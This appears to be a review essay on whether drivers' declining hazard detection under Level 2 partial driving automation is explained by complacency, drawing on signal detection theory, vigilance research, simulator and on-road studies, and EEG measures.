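# Missed hazards under partial driving automation, and whether complacency explains them

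## What partial automation asks of drivers and how missed hazards are counted

Under partial driving automation, the car steers and controls its own speed while the driver watches the road. The driver has to notice whatever the car fails to handle and respond in time. Psychologists have studied this sort of work since the Second World War, mostly outside cars, and have repeatedly found that people watching for infrequent events miss more of them as time goes on. Drivers in experiments show the same decline, and in some experiments it is steeper in an automated car than in one people drive themselves. The usual explanation is automation complacency, meaning that drivers trust the system and so check it less often than they should. But detection also declines during manual driving, when there is no such system to trust, so it is unclear how much of the decline complacency explains.

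### What a Level 2 system leaves to the driver

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from none (Level 0) to full (Level 5), in its *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). It calls Level 2 "partial driving automation". A Level 2 system continuously steers, accelerates and brakes while it is on, and the driver does the rest. Canellas and Haga (2020), in *Unsafe At Any Level*, quote the standard on the driver's duty, which applies at all times: the driver "supervises the driving automation system and intervenes as necessary to maintain safe operation". A Level 2 car may well detect a slower vehicle ahead and brake for it, but the definition doesn't guarantee that it will detect any particular hazard, so the driver has to watch for all of them.

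Canellas and Haga think that leaving the driver to monitor the automation is a bad way to divide the work. They call it leftover allocation, in which engineers automate whatever they can and assume that a human will do the rest. Here the rest is monitoring, which people do badly over long periods.

A fatal crash in San Antonio, Texas, shows what partial automation can leave to the driver. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes the crash. On the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling along Interstate 10 at about 75 mph with BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, engaged. A Honda CR-V was stationary in the same lane. Ford had designed the cruise control to ignore stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, because at long range the sensors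 can mistake a sign or a bridge abutment for a stopped car, and needless sudden braking endangers the traffic behind. The owner's manual did not mention this limit. Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, was on but did not detect a hazard, and the collision warning did not activate. Neither the Mach-E nor its driver braked or steered before the collision, which killed the Honda's driver.

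An attentive driver could have seen the Honda. The road was straight and lit, with a clear view for about 1,300 feet, or about twelve seconds at that speed, and a driver further ahead had changed lanes in time to avoid it. The Ford's driver was using the console screen for directions to a charging station. A camera that tracks the driver's gaze had triggered two alerts in the last thirty seconds, but in response to where he was looking, not to the Honda. In the final five seconds he looked at the road for at most about a second.

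The NTSB attributed the crash to distraction and overreliance on the automation, so it is a poor example of an attentive driver missing a hazard. A single crash also can't show how often drivers miss hazards. But this crash does show a hazard that only the driver was in a position to detect.

### Hits, misses and readiness to respond

To measure how well drivers do this job, experimenters need many hazards and a rule for scoring each one. Most borrow the rule from signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people decide on uncertain evidence. Responding to a hazard is a hit, and failing to respond is a miss. Responding to a harmless event is a false alarm, and not responding is a correct rejection. The hit rate is the share of hazards that draw a response, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless events that do.

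In *Boring but Demanding*, Mishler and Chen simulated a Level 2 drive by showing 117 licensed drivers a 45-minute video of the road ahead, in which an oncoming car passed about every two seconds. Of the 1,350 oncoming cars, 68 crossed the centre line, and participants had to press the space bar when they saw one do it. A press within five seconds was a hit. Otherwise the crossing counted as a miss. A press for a car that stayed in its lane was a false alarm.

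False alarms matter because someone who pressed the bar for every car would have a perfect hit rate and be no use as a lookout. The hit rate mixes up two things, and signal detection theory offers a way to separate them. Suppose that each event gives the observer some amount of evidence of danger. Hazards give more on average than harmless events, but there is overlap: a car that wanders within its lane may look worse than one that has only just begun to cross. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages. The response criterion, written c, is the amount of evidence at which the observer responds. The formulas are:

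d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The z of a proportion is the number of standard deviations between the middle of the bell-shaped normal curve and the point with that proportion of the curve below it. It is negative if the point lies below the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1, z(93%) is about 1.5, and z(2%) is about −2. When c is zero, the observer's miss rate equals their false-alarm rate. A positive c means the observer wants more evidence before responding. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the formulas and the methods for computing them.

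For a driver with a d′ of 3.0 and a c of 0, z(hit rate) = d′/2 − c = 1.5 and z(false-alarm rate) = −d′/2 − c = −1.5, which correspond to a hit rate of about 93% and a false-alarm rate of about 7%. If the driver becomes more reluctant to respond, so that c rises to 0.5 while d′ stays at 3.0, the z values become 1.0 and −2.0. Hits fall to about 84% and false alarms to about 2%. The driver now misses about 16 hazards in a hundred instead of 7, despite being just as good at telling hazards from harmless events. Ford similarly accepted more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms when it had its cruise control ignore stationary objects at high speed.

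A loss of sensitivity can produce the same hit rate. If c stays at 0 and d′ drops to 2.0, the hit rate is again about 84%, but the false alarm rate rises to about 16%.

Drivers can also miss hazards because they are not looking, which the two formulas do not account for. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the field, point out that an observer who stops attending for part of a watch makes fewer responses of every kind, and that this is hard to distinguish in the scores from a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity. If the driver in the example ignores one event in ten and is otherwise unchanged, hits fall to 84% and false alarms to 6%. The formulas then give a lower d′ and a higher c, although neither sensitivity nor criterion changed while the driver was looking.

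| The driver in the example | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 93% | 7% | 3.0 | 0 |
| More reluctant to respond | 84% | 2% | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Worse at telling hazards from harmless events | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |
| Ignoring one event in ten | 84% | 6% | 2.5 | 0.3 |

This bears directly on complacency, since a complacent driver is someone who looks too seldom. Detection scores alone will not pick that driver out.

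The last three rows of the table differ only in their false-alarm rate, which in practice is the weak point of the method. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) note in *Beyond detection rate* that observers in the classic watching tasks raise very few false alarms. A rate that starts near zero has little room to fall, so researchers cannot tell a stricter criterion from a loss of sensitivity. Some tasks have no defined harmless events, only hazards that appear at random times, so a false-alarm rate cannot be computed. Response times do not distinguish the two changes either, because, as Klein and Feltmate observe, both should make people slower.

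### The vigilance decrement

Systematic research on long watches began with British aircrew in the Second World War. Radar observers patrolled the Bay of Biscay, watching for blips that indicated German submarines. Though well trained and motivated, they missed more blips the longer they had been on watch. At the Royal Air Force's request, the psychologist Norman Mackworth built a laboratory version of the job, in which observers watched a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and reported the occasional double step. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies chapter, reports that their accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then more gradually for the rest of the session. Many later experiments found the same pattern, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. The decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of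 it occurred in the first 15.

Researchers have argued since the early 1960s about what causes the vigilance decrement, the decline in detection as a watch goes on. Klein and Feltmate trace the dispute to two papers from 1963, one of which attributed the decline to a stricter criterion for reporting a signal and the other to a loss of sensitivity. A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues, covering 138 experimental conditions, found some loss of sensitivity in the great majority of them. More recent critics doubt that result, partly because false alarms were scarce in many of the experiments.

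Mishler and Chen's simulated drive shows the decrement in a Level 2 setting, and also how hard it is to separate its causes. They divided the 68 hazards into four successive quarters. The hit rate fell from 98.7% in the first quarter to 96.6% in the second and 93.4% in the third, then levelled off at 93.8% in the fourth. Average response time rose from 1.03 to 1.11 seconds, a small change equal to about nine feet of road at 75 mph. The change in misses is more serious, since the miss rate more than quadrupled, from 1.3% to 6.2%.

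Both sensitivity and criterion seem to have shifted. False alarms were 2.7% in the first quarter and 2.1% in the last, with no reliable trend. With the group averages, the formulas above give a d′ that falls from about 4.2 to 3.6 and a c that rises from about −0.15 to 0.25. If sensitivity had not changed, the shift in criterion would have lowered the hit rate only to about 97%. Mishler and Chen used a different pair of measures and also found that participants became both less sensitive and more reluctant to respond. They advise caution about such measures, since false alarms were few and varied a lot from person to person, and a participant who occasionally stopped looking would produce much the same pattern.

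There are other reasons to be cautious about the exact figures. The participants, mostly young and recruited through a university, sat at a monitor and could not take over the car. Two-thirds also had to answer occasional spoken questions. The hazards were all of one kind and appeared about every 35 to 40 seconds, far more often than on any ordinary road. Since nobody drove manually, the experiment cannot show how much of the fall was due to automation.

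### A lower average and a steeper fall

"Reduced detection under automation" can mean that drivers detect fewer hazards over the whole drive, or that their detection falls more steeply as the drive goes on. Either can happen without the other. The invented hit rates below are for one manual drive and two automated ones.

| Drive | First quarter | Second | Third | Last | Average | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
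| Manual | 96% | 94% | 92% | 90% | 93% | 6 points |
| Automated, lower throughout | 90% | 88% | 86% | 84% | 87% | 6 points |
| Automated, steeper fall | 96% | 92% | 84% | 76% | 87% | 20 points |

Both automated drives average 87%, six points below the manual one, so a study that published only averages would make them look identical. In the first, the driver does worse than in manual driving from the first minute, but the gap doesn't grow. In the second, the driver starts level with manual driving and then falls behind. The manual decline is the six-point fall during the manual drive. The excess decline is how much more the driver's performance falls under automation than in manual driving, which is zero in the first automated drive and 14 points in the second. In a statistical analysis, the lower average shows up as an overall effect of driving mode, and the excess decline as an interaction,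 meaning that the effect of time depends on the mode.

Experiments have also separated how many signals observers detect from how much their detection declines over time. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes work by Adams and his associates, who had observers watch between 6 and 36 sources of signals for several hours. The observers' detection declined little or not at all, but they missed many signals throughout.

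Declines in detection are hard to compare when the two groups start from different levels. A drop from 99% to 95% and a drop from 90% to 86% are both four percentage points, but on the z scale the first is more than three times as large. An excess decline is easiest to interpret when manual drivers and drivers using automation begin the drive detecting hazards about equally well.

Complacency can explain a decline in hazard detection during a drive only if it grows over that drive, with drivers checking less and less as the car continues to behave well. Drivers might trust the car too much from the moment they switch the system on, but that could lower their average detection without making it decline faster. Complacency also has to explain the extra decline under automation, because detection also declines in manual driving, where there is no automated system to check.

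## Hazard detection in automated and manual drives compared

To show that hazard detection declines more under automation than in manual driving, an experiment must include a manual drive, last long enough for detection to fall, and contain enough hazards to track the fall. Few experiments meet all three conditions. The evidence that detection of road hazards falls more steeply under automation comes mainly from a group led by the psychologist Eric Greenlee at Texas Tech University, whose experiments did not include a manual drive at first.

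### Forty minutes in an automated car

Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, asked people to watch for road hazards during a 40-minute drive in a simulated automated car. As the drive went on, the share of hazards participants detected fell steeply, and they reacted more slowly. The experiment was small. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021), a review of ways to measure attention in partially automated cars, lists 22 participants and 15 critical events, or about one event every two minutes and forty seconds.

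In KTTZ's radio report *Studying the Safety of Self-Driving Cars*, Greenlee said that participants in the group's studies detect roughly 80 or 90 percent of hazards at first, and that detection has then dropped by roughly 10 to 40 percent over 30 or 40 minutes, depending on how difficult and complex the task is. Mishler and Chen's participants lost only about five percentage points over a 45-minute video. So the size of the decline depends a great deal on which hazards the experimenter chooses.

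In questionnaires about workload and stress, Greenlee's participants also rated the monitoring as demanding and distressing, and said they found it hard to stay engaged. As McWilliams and Ward point out, people answer such questionnaires outside the drive, so the answers can't show when the strain began. They also can't show that monitoring is harder work than driving, since nobody in this experiment drove.

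The same gap affects the main result. Detection fell during an automated drive, but it might have fallen just as much if the same people had been driving manually. KTTZ reported that Greenlee and Newton planned to make that comparison next.

### The comparison with manual driving

Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton published the comparison, *Driver Vigilance Decrement Is More Severe During Automated Driving Than Manual Driving*, online in 2022 and in print in 2024. Two later papers give accounts of its findings that don't quite match.

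In *On investigating drivers’ attention allocation during partially-automated driving* (Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi, 2024), participants drove a simulated car in either manual or partially automated mode. They had to press a button whenever they saw a vehicle stopped unsafely in their lane, and do nothing if it had stopped safely. Their performance did not change over time in manual mode, but in automated mode they gave more false alarms and became worse at telling hazards from harmless vehicles.

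Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, add that the task lasted 40 minutes. They found no significant overall difference between the two modes, but a significantly larger decline under automation. They too mention the false alarms and poorer discrimination, but do not say that manual performance held steady.

The phrase "more severe" in the title suggests that manual drivers' hazard detection also declined somewhat, although the phrase could apply even if it had not. The decline may have been too small to distinguish from zero, or it may have appeared on one measure but not another. Neither summary gives detection rates for successive parts of the drive, so it is unclear whether detection declined less in manual drives than in automated ones or did not decline at all.

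Whether manual drivers also got worse at detecting hazards matters for the complacency explanation. If their performance stayed level, the entire decline under automation was beyond that seen in manual driving, and this experiment has no manual decline that complacency would fail to explain. If their performance declined a little, part of the decline under automation may have the same cause. Mishler and Chen, citing earlier work, describe the vigilance decrement as robust in manual driving, but that does not establish whether it occurred in this task.

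Under automation, Greenlee's participants gave more false alarms as the drive went on. Looking at the road less often should by itself reduce false alarms along with hits, so a loss of sensitivity is the more natural reading. The result doesn't rule out reduced checking, however, because drivers who looked up late and guessed might also give more false alarms.

Little other research is comparable to this experiment. *Auditory Vigilance Decrement in Drivers of a Partially Automated Vehicle* (Brooks, 2024), a pilot study at Old Dominion University, found no vigilance decrement in either mode. Nine people drove a simulator, some manually and some with automation, in four five-minute drives. They were asked to press a button when they heard a tone above 500 hertz, so the study did not measure detection of road hazards. One group had at most four people, so a real decline could easily have gone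 unnoticed. The manual group was less accurate overall and more reluctant to respond, perhaps because they were also steering.

### When "falls more" depends on the scale

Even a full set of detection rates may not show clearly which group declined more. In an invented example, manual drivers detect 98% of hazards at the start and 93% at the end, while drivers using automation go from 90% to 75%. In percentage points, the second fall is three times as large as the first.

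Many statistical analyses of hits and misses instead use log-odds, the natural logarithm of the number of hits per miss. Manual drivers go from 49 hits per miss to about 13, and drivers using automation go from 9 to 3, so log-odds fall further for the manual drivers. On the z scale, which underlies d′, the two falls are almost the same.

| Way of measuring the fall | Manual, 98% to 93% | Automated, 90% to 75% | Larger fall |
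|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 5 | 15 | Automated |
| z units | 0.58 | 0.61 | Nearly equal |
| Log-odds | 1.31 | 1.10 | Manual |

For road safety, the percentage points matter most, because fifteen more missed hazards in every hundred are worse than five. It is harder to choose a measure for judging whether automation adds a cause of decline that manual driving lacks. The same loss of ability lowers the detection rate by fewer percentage points when the rate starts near the top of the range. A single process that took 0.6 off both groups' z scores would therefore produce almost exactly the figures in the table. The automated drivers would lose three times as many percentage points only because they started lower.

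Analyzing the same data as percentages and as log-odds could therefore give opposite interactions between time and driving mode. The direction of the interaction does not depend on the scale if the two groups start at the same level, or if automated drivers start better and finish worse.

In Greenlee's comparison, automated drivers may have started out better at detecting hazards than manual drivers and ended up worse. This must be so if the two modes had the same average, as Lee and colleagues' summary might suggest, and detection fell more steeply under automation. But a statistically non-significant difference does not show that the averages were equal. The automated drivers may have been slightly worse from the start, in which case the choice of scale could still matter.

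### Drivers who look in time but react late

More recent comparisons have mostly used short drives. They can show whether drivers respond worse under automation, but not whether they get worse faster.

Lee and colleagues ran the most detailed of these at the University of Leeds, using a real Jaguar inside a moving dome with the road projected around it. Forty-eight regular drivers aged 25 to 63 each drove through a town four times, twice by day and twice after dark. In each lighting condition they drove once manually and once with a hands-off Level 2 system, which kept the car in its lane at 30 mph. The experimenters told the drivers the system could not detect or respond to hazards.

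Each drive lasted about nine minutes and contained six events, roughly one a minute. In three of them, a pedestrian from the left, a pedestrian from the right or an oncoming car moved into the driver's path, and the driver had to brake or steer to avoid a crash. In the other three, a similar pedestrian or car approached and then stopped.

Participants wore glasses that tracked their gaze. Lee and colleagues found no significant difference between automated and manual driving in how soon drivers first looked at any of the three real hazards. They found a difference only for the left-hand pedestrian who stopped at the kerb, whom drivers looked at about half a second earlier under automation. They suspect this was chance, because up to the kerb this pedestrian behaved exactly like the one who crossed, for whom they found no such difference.

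Drivers' reactions showed a different pattern. The table gives the average time from when the hazard developed (for instance, when the pedestrian began to cross) to when drivers first braked or steered.

| Hazard | Manual driving | Level 2 | Delay under Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian from the left | 0.58 s before | 0.39 s after | 0.97 s |
| Pedestrian from the right | 0.02 s after | 0.66 s after | 0.64 s |
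| Oncoming car | 1.64 s before | 0.59 s before | 1.05 s |

At 30 mph, a car travels 28 to 46 feet during these delays. They are far longer than the slowing in Mishler and Chen's video task, which was less than a tenth of a second. But drivers must rarely have failed to react at all, because the analysis of reactions included 184 to 189 of the 192 possible trials for each real hazard, and technical faults accounted for some of the rest.

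Drivers using automation were also less likely to react to the pedestrians who stopped. In Lee and colleagues' statistical model, a typical driver after dark has about a 42% chance of braking or steering for the right-hand pedestrian in manual driving, and about a 5% chance under automation. Later reactions to real hazards and fewer reactions to harmless ones look like a stricter response criterion. The drivers had looked at the pedestrian but waited for stronger evidence before responding.

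The drivers using automation may have waited because the experimenters had asked them to keep it engaged as much as possible, and braking for every pedestrian near the kerb would have kept switching it off. A manual driver could ease off the accelerator slightly without this problem. Lee and colleagues suggest that drivers may also have expected the car to respond, despite the warning, or needed extra time to get their hands back on the wheel. Only the first of these two explanations is close to complacency, and the reaction times cannot show which is correct. The researchers also counted any look of a tenth of a second or more, so a recorded look does not show that the driver recognised the danger.

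At night, drivers were slower to look at the pedestrians from the left, but lighting did not change the size of automation's effect or how quickly drivers reacted to the real hazards.

A nine-minute drive is too short to show much of a vigilance decrement, and Lee and colleagues did not test for one, but they did check whether drivers' behavior changed as they met more events. Most measures did not change, and the changes that did appear seemed to reflect learning. Drivers looked sooner at the oncoming car that turned across their path, and they reacted less often to the left-hand pedestrian who stopped.

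Other researchers have found similar delays. The simulator study *When Takeovers Require Cognitive Control* compared manual driving with partial automation on urban roads, where drivers encountered crossing pedestrians and oncoming vehicles without any alert. Drivers again responded less proactively under automation. Some also had to do a memory task, which disrupted their responses more when the car was automated, especially for hazards that did not stand out, such as a pedestrian gradually nearing the road.

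At Macquarie University in Sydney, participants drove about six kilometres in automated and non-automated modes. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) reports that they travelled further before reacting to hazards under automation, both when they could anticipate the hazard, such as a car with its indicator on, and when it was a surprise, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a sign. Yet they rated their own situational awareness higher under automation than when driving manually. George Nasser, the study's lead author, links the slower reactions to growing trust in the vehicle. That may be right, but slower reactions over six kilometres don't show that trust grew during the drive or that it caused the delay.

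### Failures without a warning

Some researchers stage the hazard as a fault in the automation. In *Do Hands-On or Hands-Off Drivers Perform Better?*, Hussain, Large and Harvey describe a silent failure as one in which the system cannot handle a situation but does not detect this, so it gives the driver no alert. Lee and colleagues report that in this experiment drivers with their hands on the wheel reacted faster than those with their hands off. Hand position could therefore explain part of the delay in the Leeds study.

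Studies of silent failures often have no manual group, because their purpose is to improve the automated car. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, exposed 48 drivers to six silent failures each to compare windscreen displays. They cite an earlier experiment by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues, which compared silent failures with manual driving and found that drivers braked later in the silent failures.

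McWilliams and Ward review several experiments with only one or two critical events per drive. In one, with 168 participants, a parked van suddenly pulled out, and drivers responded more slowly under automation than in manual driving. In another, with 30 participants and two events per drive, the researchers found no significant difference between the modes. McWilliams and Ward treat the slower responses as signs of a vigilance decrement. But a slower response to a single event doesn't show that vigilance declined during the drive, because drivers using automation might have been just as slow in the first minute.

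### Pressing a button or pressing the brake

Greenlee's participants pressed a button when they saw a hazard. Lee and colleagues count this as a shortcoming because real drivers have to brake or steer. But a button press is the same movement in automated and manual drives, and it needs no decision about whether to take over from the car, so it comes closer to measuring detection alone.

Comparing button presses in the two modes is not quite fair, because a driver using automation has only the button to operate, whereas a manual driver has to press it while steering and controlling speed. This could make manual drivers look worse at detecting hazards than they are. A braking task would probably favour manual drivers even if detection were equally good in both modes, because they already have a foot near the pedals and both hands on the wheel, while a driver using hands-off automation has to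 move into position and override the system.

Lee and colleagues counted any steering movement of more than two degrees as a reaction. Manual drivers steer all the time, so some of the early reactions recorded for them may have been ordinary lane keeping. This can't have happened very often, or the drivers would have appeared to react to nearly every pedestrian who stopped, and they did not.

These biases affect the average more than the decline. If pressing a button while steering slightly lowers manual drivers' hit rate, it should do so from the first minute. It would distort the excess decline only if this effect changed during the drive, for instance if steering became more tiring or the button became easier to use with practice.

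### Hazards every few minutes

A 40-minute drive with 15 hazards has far more hazards than an ordinary trip. McWilliams and Ward cite an analysis of one partially automated vehicle on real roads in which drivers had to step in once every 150 to 250 miles. At 75 mph, that is about once every two to three hours, so most 40-minute drives would include no such event.

Experimenters present many hazards in a short time because testing each person on only one would require a great many participants and could not track how anyone's performance declines. But McWilliams and Ward warn that frequent hazards may themselves keep drivers alert. Such experiments may therefore underestimate how badly drivers would do on a quiet motorway after an hour in which nothing has happened.

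Participants can also come to expect a hazard. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) describes a simulator study in which every automated trial included a silent failure that steered the car towards a collision with a motorcycle. The researchers told participants that they would need to intervene when the car behaved unsafely. They varied the motorcycle's position so that participants could not learn where to look, but after a trial or two participants could still have learned that something would go wrong.

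Experiments are a limited test of complacency when the car fails every few minutes or the experimenter has told drivers that it cannot detect hazards. Drivers become complacent about a system that has worked well for a long time, and they have little reason to trust the car in these experiments. If they still detect fewer hazards with the automation on, either they come to trust a plainly unreliable car or something else is reducing their attention.

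### Students, simulators and real roads

Many of the participants have been students. Texas Tech students took part in the 2019 follow-up to Greenlee's first experiment, and Mishler and Chen's participants received course credit. The comparison between modes is fair because students drove in both, but the difference may be larger or smaller in other drivers. Lee and colleagues cite a simulator study in which darkness reduced hazard perception by 35% in experienced drivers and by 67% in novices. Automation might also affect novices and experienced drivers differently, which a study of students alone would not reveal.

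Greenlee told KTTZ that people in simulators usually behave much as they would in real life, "if not better". If they do behave better, perhaps because they know that someone is watching, real drivers may miss more hazards than the experiments suggest. But drivers may also watch more carefully on real roads, where they could get hurt.

A broader question is whether these tasks resemble the ones on which vigilance theory rests. *From Mackworth's clock to the open road* (Cabrall, Happee and de Winter, 2016) lists 18 features from the most cited vigilance research, such as an isolated observer, rare signals, frequent harmless events and a long session, and checks for them in 69 tasks from 39 publications on vigilance in driving. Tasks in which both the signal and the response belonged to normal driving had on average 36% of the features. The remaining tasks, in which people responded to artificial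 signals or in artificial ways, had 64%.

Cabrall and colleagues conclude that driving studies have little in common with the classic vigilance decrement. Their figures also point to poor reporting. Researchers did not specify whether 46% of the features were present in the normal driving tasks, compared with 13% in the other tasks. About 18% of the features were definitely absent from the driving tasks and 23% from the others. Among the features that researchers did specify, about two-thirds matched in the driving tasks and about three-quarters in the others, a much smaller gap than when all features are counted. Researchers reported how often signals occurred for only 21% of the driving tasks, although this is one of the main things needed to predict a decrement.

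Greenlee's task came later, but by these rules it would count as artificial because pressing a button isn't part of normal driving. It closely resembles a classic vigilance task, with rare hazards, harmless stopped vehicles and a long session. A vigilance decrement is therefore unsurprising, and it is harder to tell how much of the result would carry over to a real car.

Cabrall and colleagues also found that manual driving in simulators differs from manual driving on the road. Researchers required a fixed speed or lane position in 74% of the simulator tasks and 36% of the road tasks. Other traffic was present in 48% of the simulator tasks and 91% of the road tasks. A manual driver has less to do than usual on an empty simulated road at a fixed speed. If boredom contributes to the decline, such a drive could exaggerate the manual decline, making the excess decline under automation look smaller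 than it would be in traffic.

Testing this on real roads is difficult, because researchers cannot safely stage near-collisions there. On-road experiments have had to measure drivers' attention without hazards.

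## Attention measured without hazards

To measure attention without hazards, researchers time responses to harmless signals, record brain activity and eye closure, track where drivers look, and film commuters to see when they yawn or text. These measures are useful in simulators too, because researchers can take them every few seconds. But a driver could do badly on any of them and still brake in time for a stopped car, so the value of each measure depends on how closely it is related to noticing hazards.

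### Response times on real roads

In the detection response task, a light, sound or vibration comes on every three to five seconds, and the driver presses a button each time. The driver doesn't have to search for anything or judge whether it is dangerous. A slow or missed press suggests that the driver had little attention to spare at that moment.

In *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues (2023) used this task on real roads. Participants drove a Tesla Model 3, a Cadillac CT6, a Volvo XC90 and a Nissan Rogue, both manually and with the car's Level 2 system on, while the researchers recorded response times over eight successive periods. Performance worsened over time, especially under automation.

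*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) pools 41 studies that compared manual driving with Level 2, and adds some details about Biondi's study. That study had 71 drivers with an average age of about 41, and response times did not differ between the modes overall. Greenlee's simulator comparison found the same pattern, but with only 26 participants, whose average age was 19. Biondi's study is therefore better evidence that the pattern extends to ordinary adults in real cars, though it did not measure hazard detection.

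As in Greenlee's comparison, equal averages would mean that drivers using automation started out better than manual drivers and ended up worse, measured here by response speed. Some simulator studies in Vasta and Biondi's review fit this pattern. Zhao and colleagues found that drivers using automation responded faster than manual drivers in the first ten minutes of an hour's drive, and Zhang and colleagues found slower responses under automation after 40 minutes. But in another study on real roads, with 30 drivers, McDonnell and colleagues found nearly the reverse. Responses were slower under automation overall and became faster as the automated drive went on.

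Responses were slowest in the Volvo, and the change over time differed from car to car. Biondi and colleagues attribute this to the design of the in-car displays and controls, though the cars differ in many other ways. If the displays and controls are responsible, part of the decline may depend on the product rather than on automation in general.

A slow press is also hard to interpret. The standard reading is that driving takes up the driver's attention and leaves less for the signal. Vasta and Biondi point out that a driver with too little to do may also respond slowly. So the steeper slowing under automation could mean that supervising the car becomes more of a strain, or that drivers' attention drifts because they have so little to do.

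Neither reading is obviously complacency. A driver who trusts the car and stops checking it should have more attention left for the signal and press the button sooner. Complacency could explain slower presses only if the driver's attention went elsewhere, such as to a daydream or the scenery.

### Brain activity and eye closure

Scanlon, Küppers and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the road*, recorded the brain activity of 28 people during two one-hour drives in a simulator, one manual and one partially automated. Both drives were set at night, and drivers could see only 80 to 100 metres ahead. The simulator held the speed at 80 km/h in both. In the manual drive, gusts of wind pushed the car sideways every 12 to 15 seconds so that the driver had to keep steering.

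An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's rhythmic electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, and researchers measure its strength in each frequency band. Scanlon and colleagues chose three bands that earlier studies had linked to fatigue and fading vigilance: alpha (8 to 12 cycles a second), theta (4 to 8) and beta (13 to 26). They recorded with a standard cap and with a small set of electrodes around the ear, which would be more practical in a car. They also used an eye tracker to measure how far the drivers' eyes were closed.

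The table shows how the cap measurements, converted from decibels to percentages, and eye closure changed from the first ten minutes to the last ten.

| Measure | Automated compared with manual | Change over the hour |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha power | 55% higher | Up 36%, both modes combined |
| Beta power | 17% higher | Up 16%, both modes combined |
| Theta power | 14% higher | Up 29%, both modes combined |
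| Eye closure index | Two to three times as high | Automated 0.05 to 0.11, manual 0.019 to 0.034 |

Scanlon and colleagues found no sign that alpha and beta rose more steeply under automation. The theta results were less clear. With the ear electrodes, theta kept rising under automation but peaked and fell back in manual driving, while with the cap the two trends did not differ significantly. Using automation changed alpha more than an hour of driving did. Overall, the EEG fits lower alertness from the start of an automated drive better than a faster loss of alertness.

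The comparison for eye closure also depends on whether the rise is measured in absolute or proportional terms. The eye-closure index rose about four times as much under automation as in manual driving, but it also started higher under automation. In proportion, the two rises were much closer, at slightly more than 100% under automation and about 80% in manual driving. Scanlon and colleagues compared the modes at each point in the drive and did not directly test whether the index rose more steeply in one of them.

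The results contain plenty of evidence that manual drivers tire too. Their typical distance from the centre of the lane grew from 53 to 62 centimetres over the hour. They rated themselves sleepier after the manual drive than before the experiment, and not significantly less sleepy than after the automated drive. About half of the total rise in alpha had happened by the second ten minutes, close to the timing of the decline in the classic watching tasks.

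The participants also had to watch for hazards. Parked cars appeared at the roadside every four to six seconds, and participants pressed a button for the 12 to 15% that stuck out into the lane. Accuracy was about 99% in both modes. Response times held steady in manual driving. Under automation, responses were slightly faster at first and slowed to about the manual level after 20 minutes. Drivers using automation seem to have lost a small early advantage, but they never did clearly worse than in manual driving.

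So people whose brain activity and eyelids suggested drowsiness could still do the task almost perfectly. The task was easy, because each car stayed in view for 3.5 seconds, compared with a fifth of a second in one of Greenlee's experiments. The accuracy figure may also overstate how well drivers detected hazards. If it covers all the parked cars, an error rate of just over 1% could still mean that they missed 8 or 9% of the hazards. Even so, higher alpha power doesn't mean that a driver is about to miss a hazard.

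Scanlon and colleagues also report that, in Greenlee's comparison, the share of hazards that participants detected fell in manual driving as well as under automation. Complacency cannot account for the decline in manual driving.

Studies on real roads have not found the difference in EEG. Vasta and Biondi list two, one with 71 drivers and one with 30, in which neither alpha nor theta differed between manual and Level 2 driving. The larger group had the same numbers of men and women as Biondi's sample, so these were probably the same people whose responses slowed more under automation. The results may disagree because a real road offers more to look at than a dark simulated one with no scenery. The studies also compared averages, which could have hidden a difference that appeared only late in the drive.

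The same brain signal can also indicate opposite states. Scanlon and colleagues treat higher alpha and theta as signs of fatigue and wandering attention, whereas Vasta and Biondi say they usually accompany greater workload as well as fatigue. Alpha also rises when people close their eyes, which the drivers using automation did more often.

### Brain responses to tones

*Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving* (Solís-Marcos, Galvao-Carmona and Kircher, 2017) measured how drivers' brains responded to particular events. Twenty people each completed six simulator drives of about five minutes each, three manual and three partially automated, at different speeds. A tone sounded every second, and they pressed a button when it was high-pitched, which was one time in five.

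The researchers measured two parts of the brain's response to the high tones. N1, a dip in voltage about a tenth of a second after the tone, reflects early perception. P3, a peak about a third of a second after the tone, reflects identifying the sound, and researchers use its size to measure how much attention the sound received. N1 was the same in both modes, but P3 was smaller under automation, so drivers seem to have heard the tones equally well but given them less thought. They still answered correctly at least 98% of the time in every condition, and no more slowly under automation.

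These drives were too short for an hour of monotony to explain the difference, and participants rated themselves no sleepier in one mode than in the other. Solís-Marcos and colleagues suggest that attention shrinks when a task is undemanding, or that people put in less effort when less is required. Complacency explains the result poorly, again because the tones had nothing to do with the car, so drivers who had stopped watching it should have had more attention for the tones. The researchers had also told participants that the automation was not fully reliable, and it did sometimes wander slightly in its lane.

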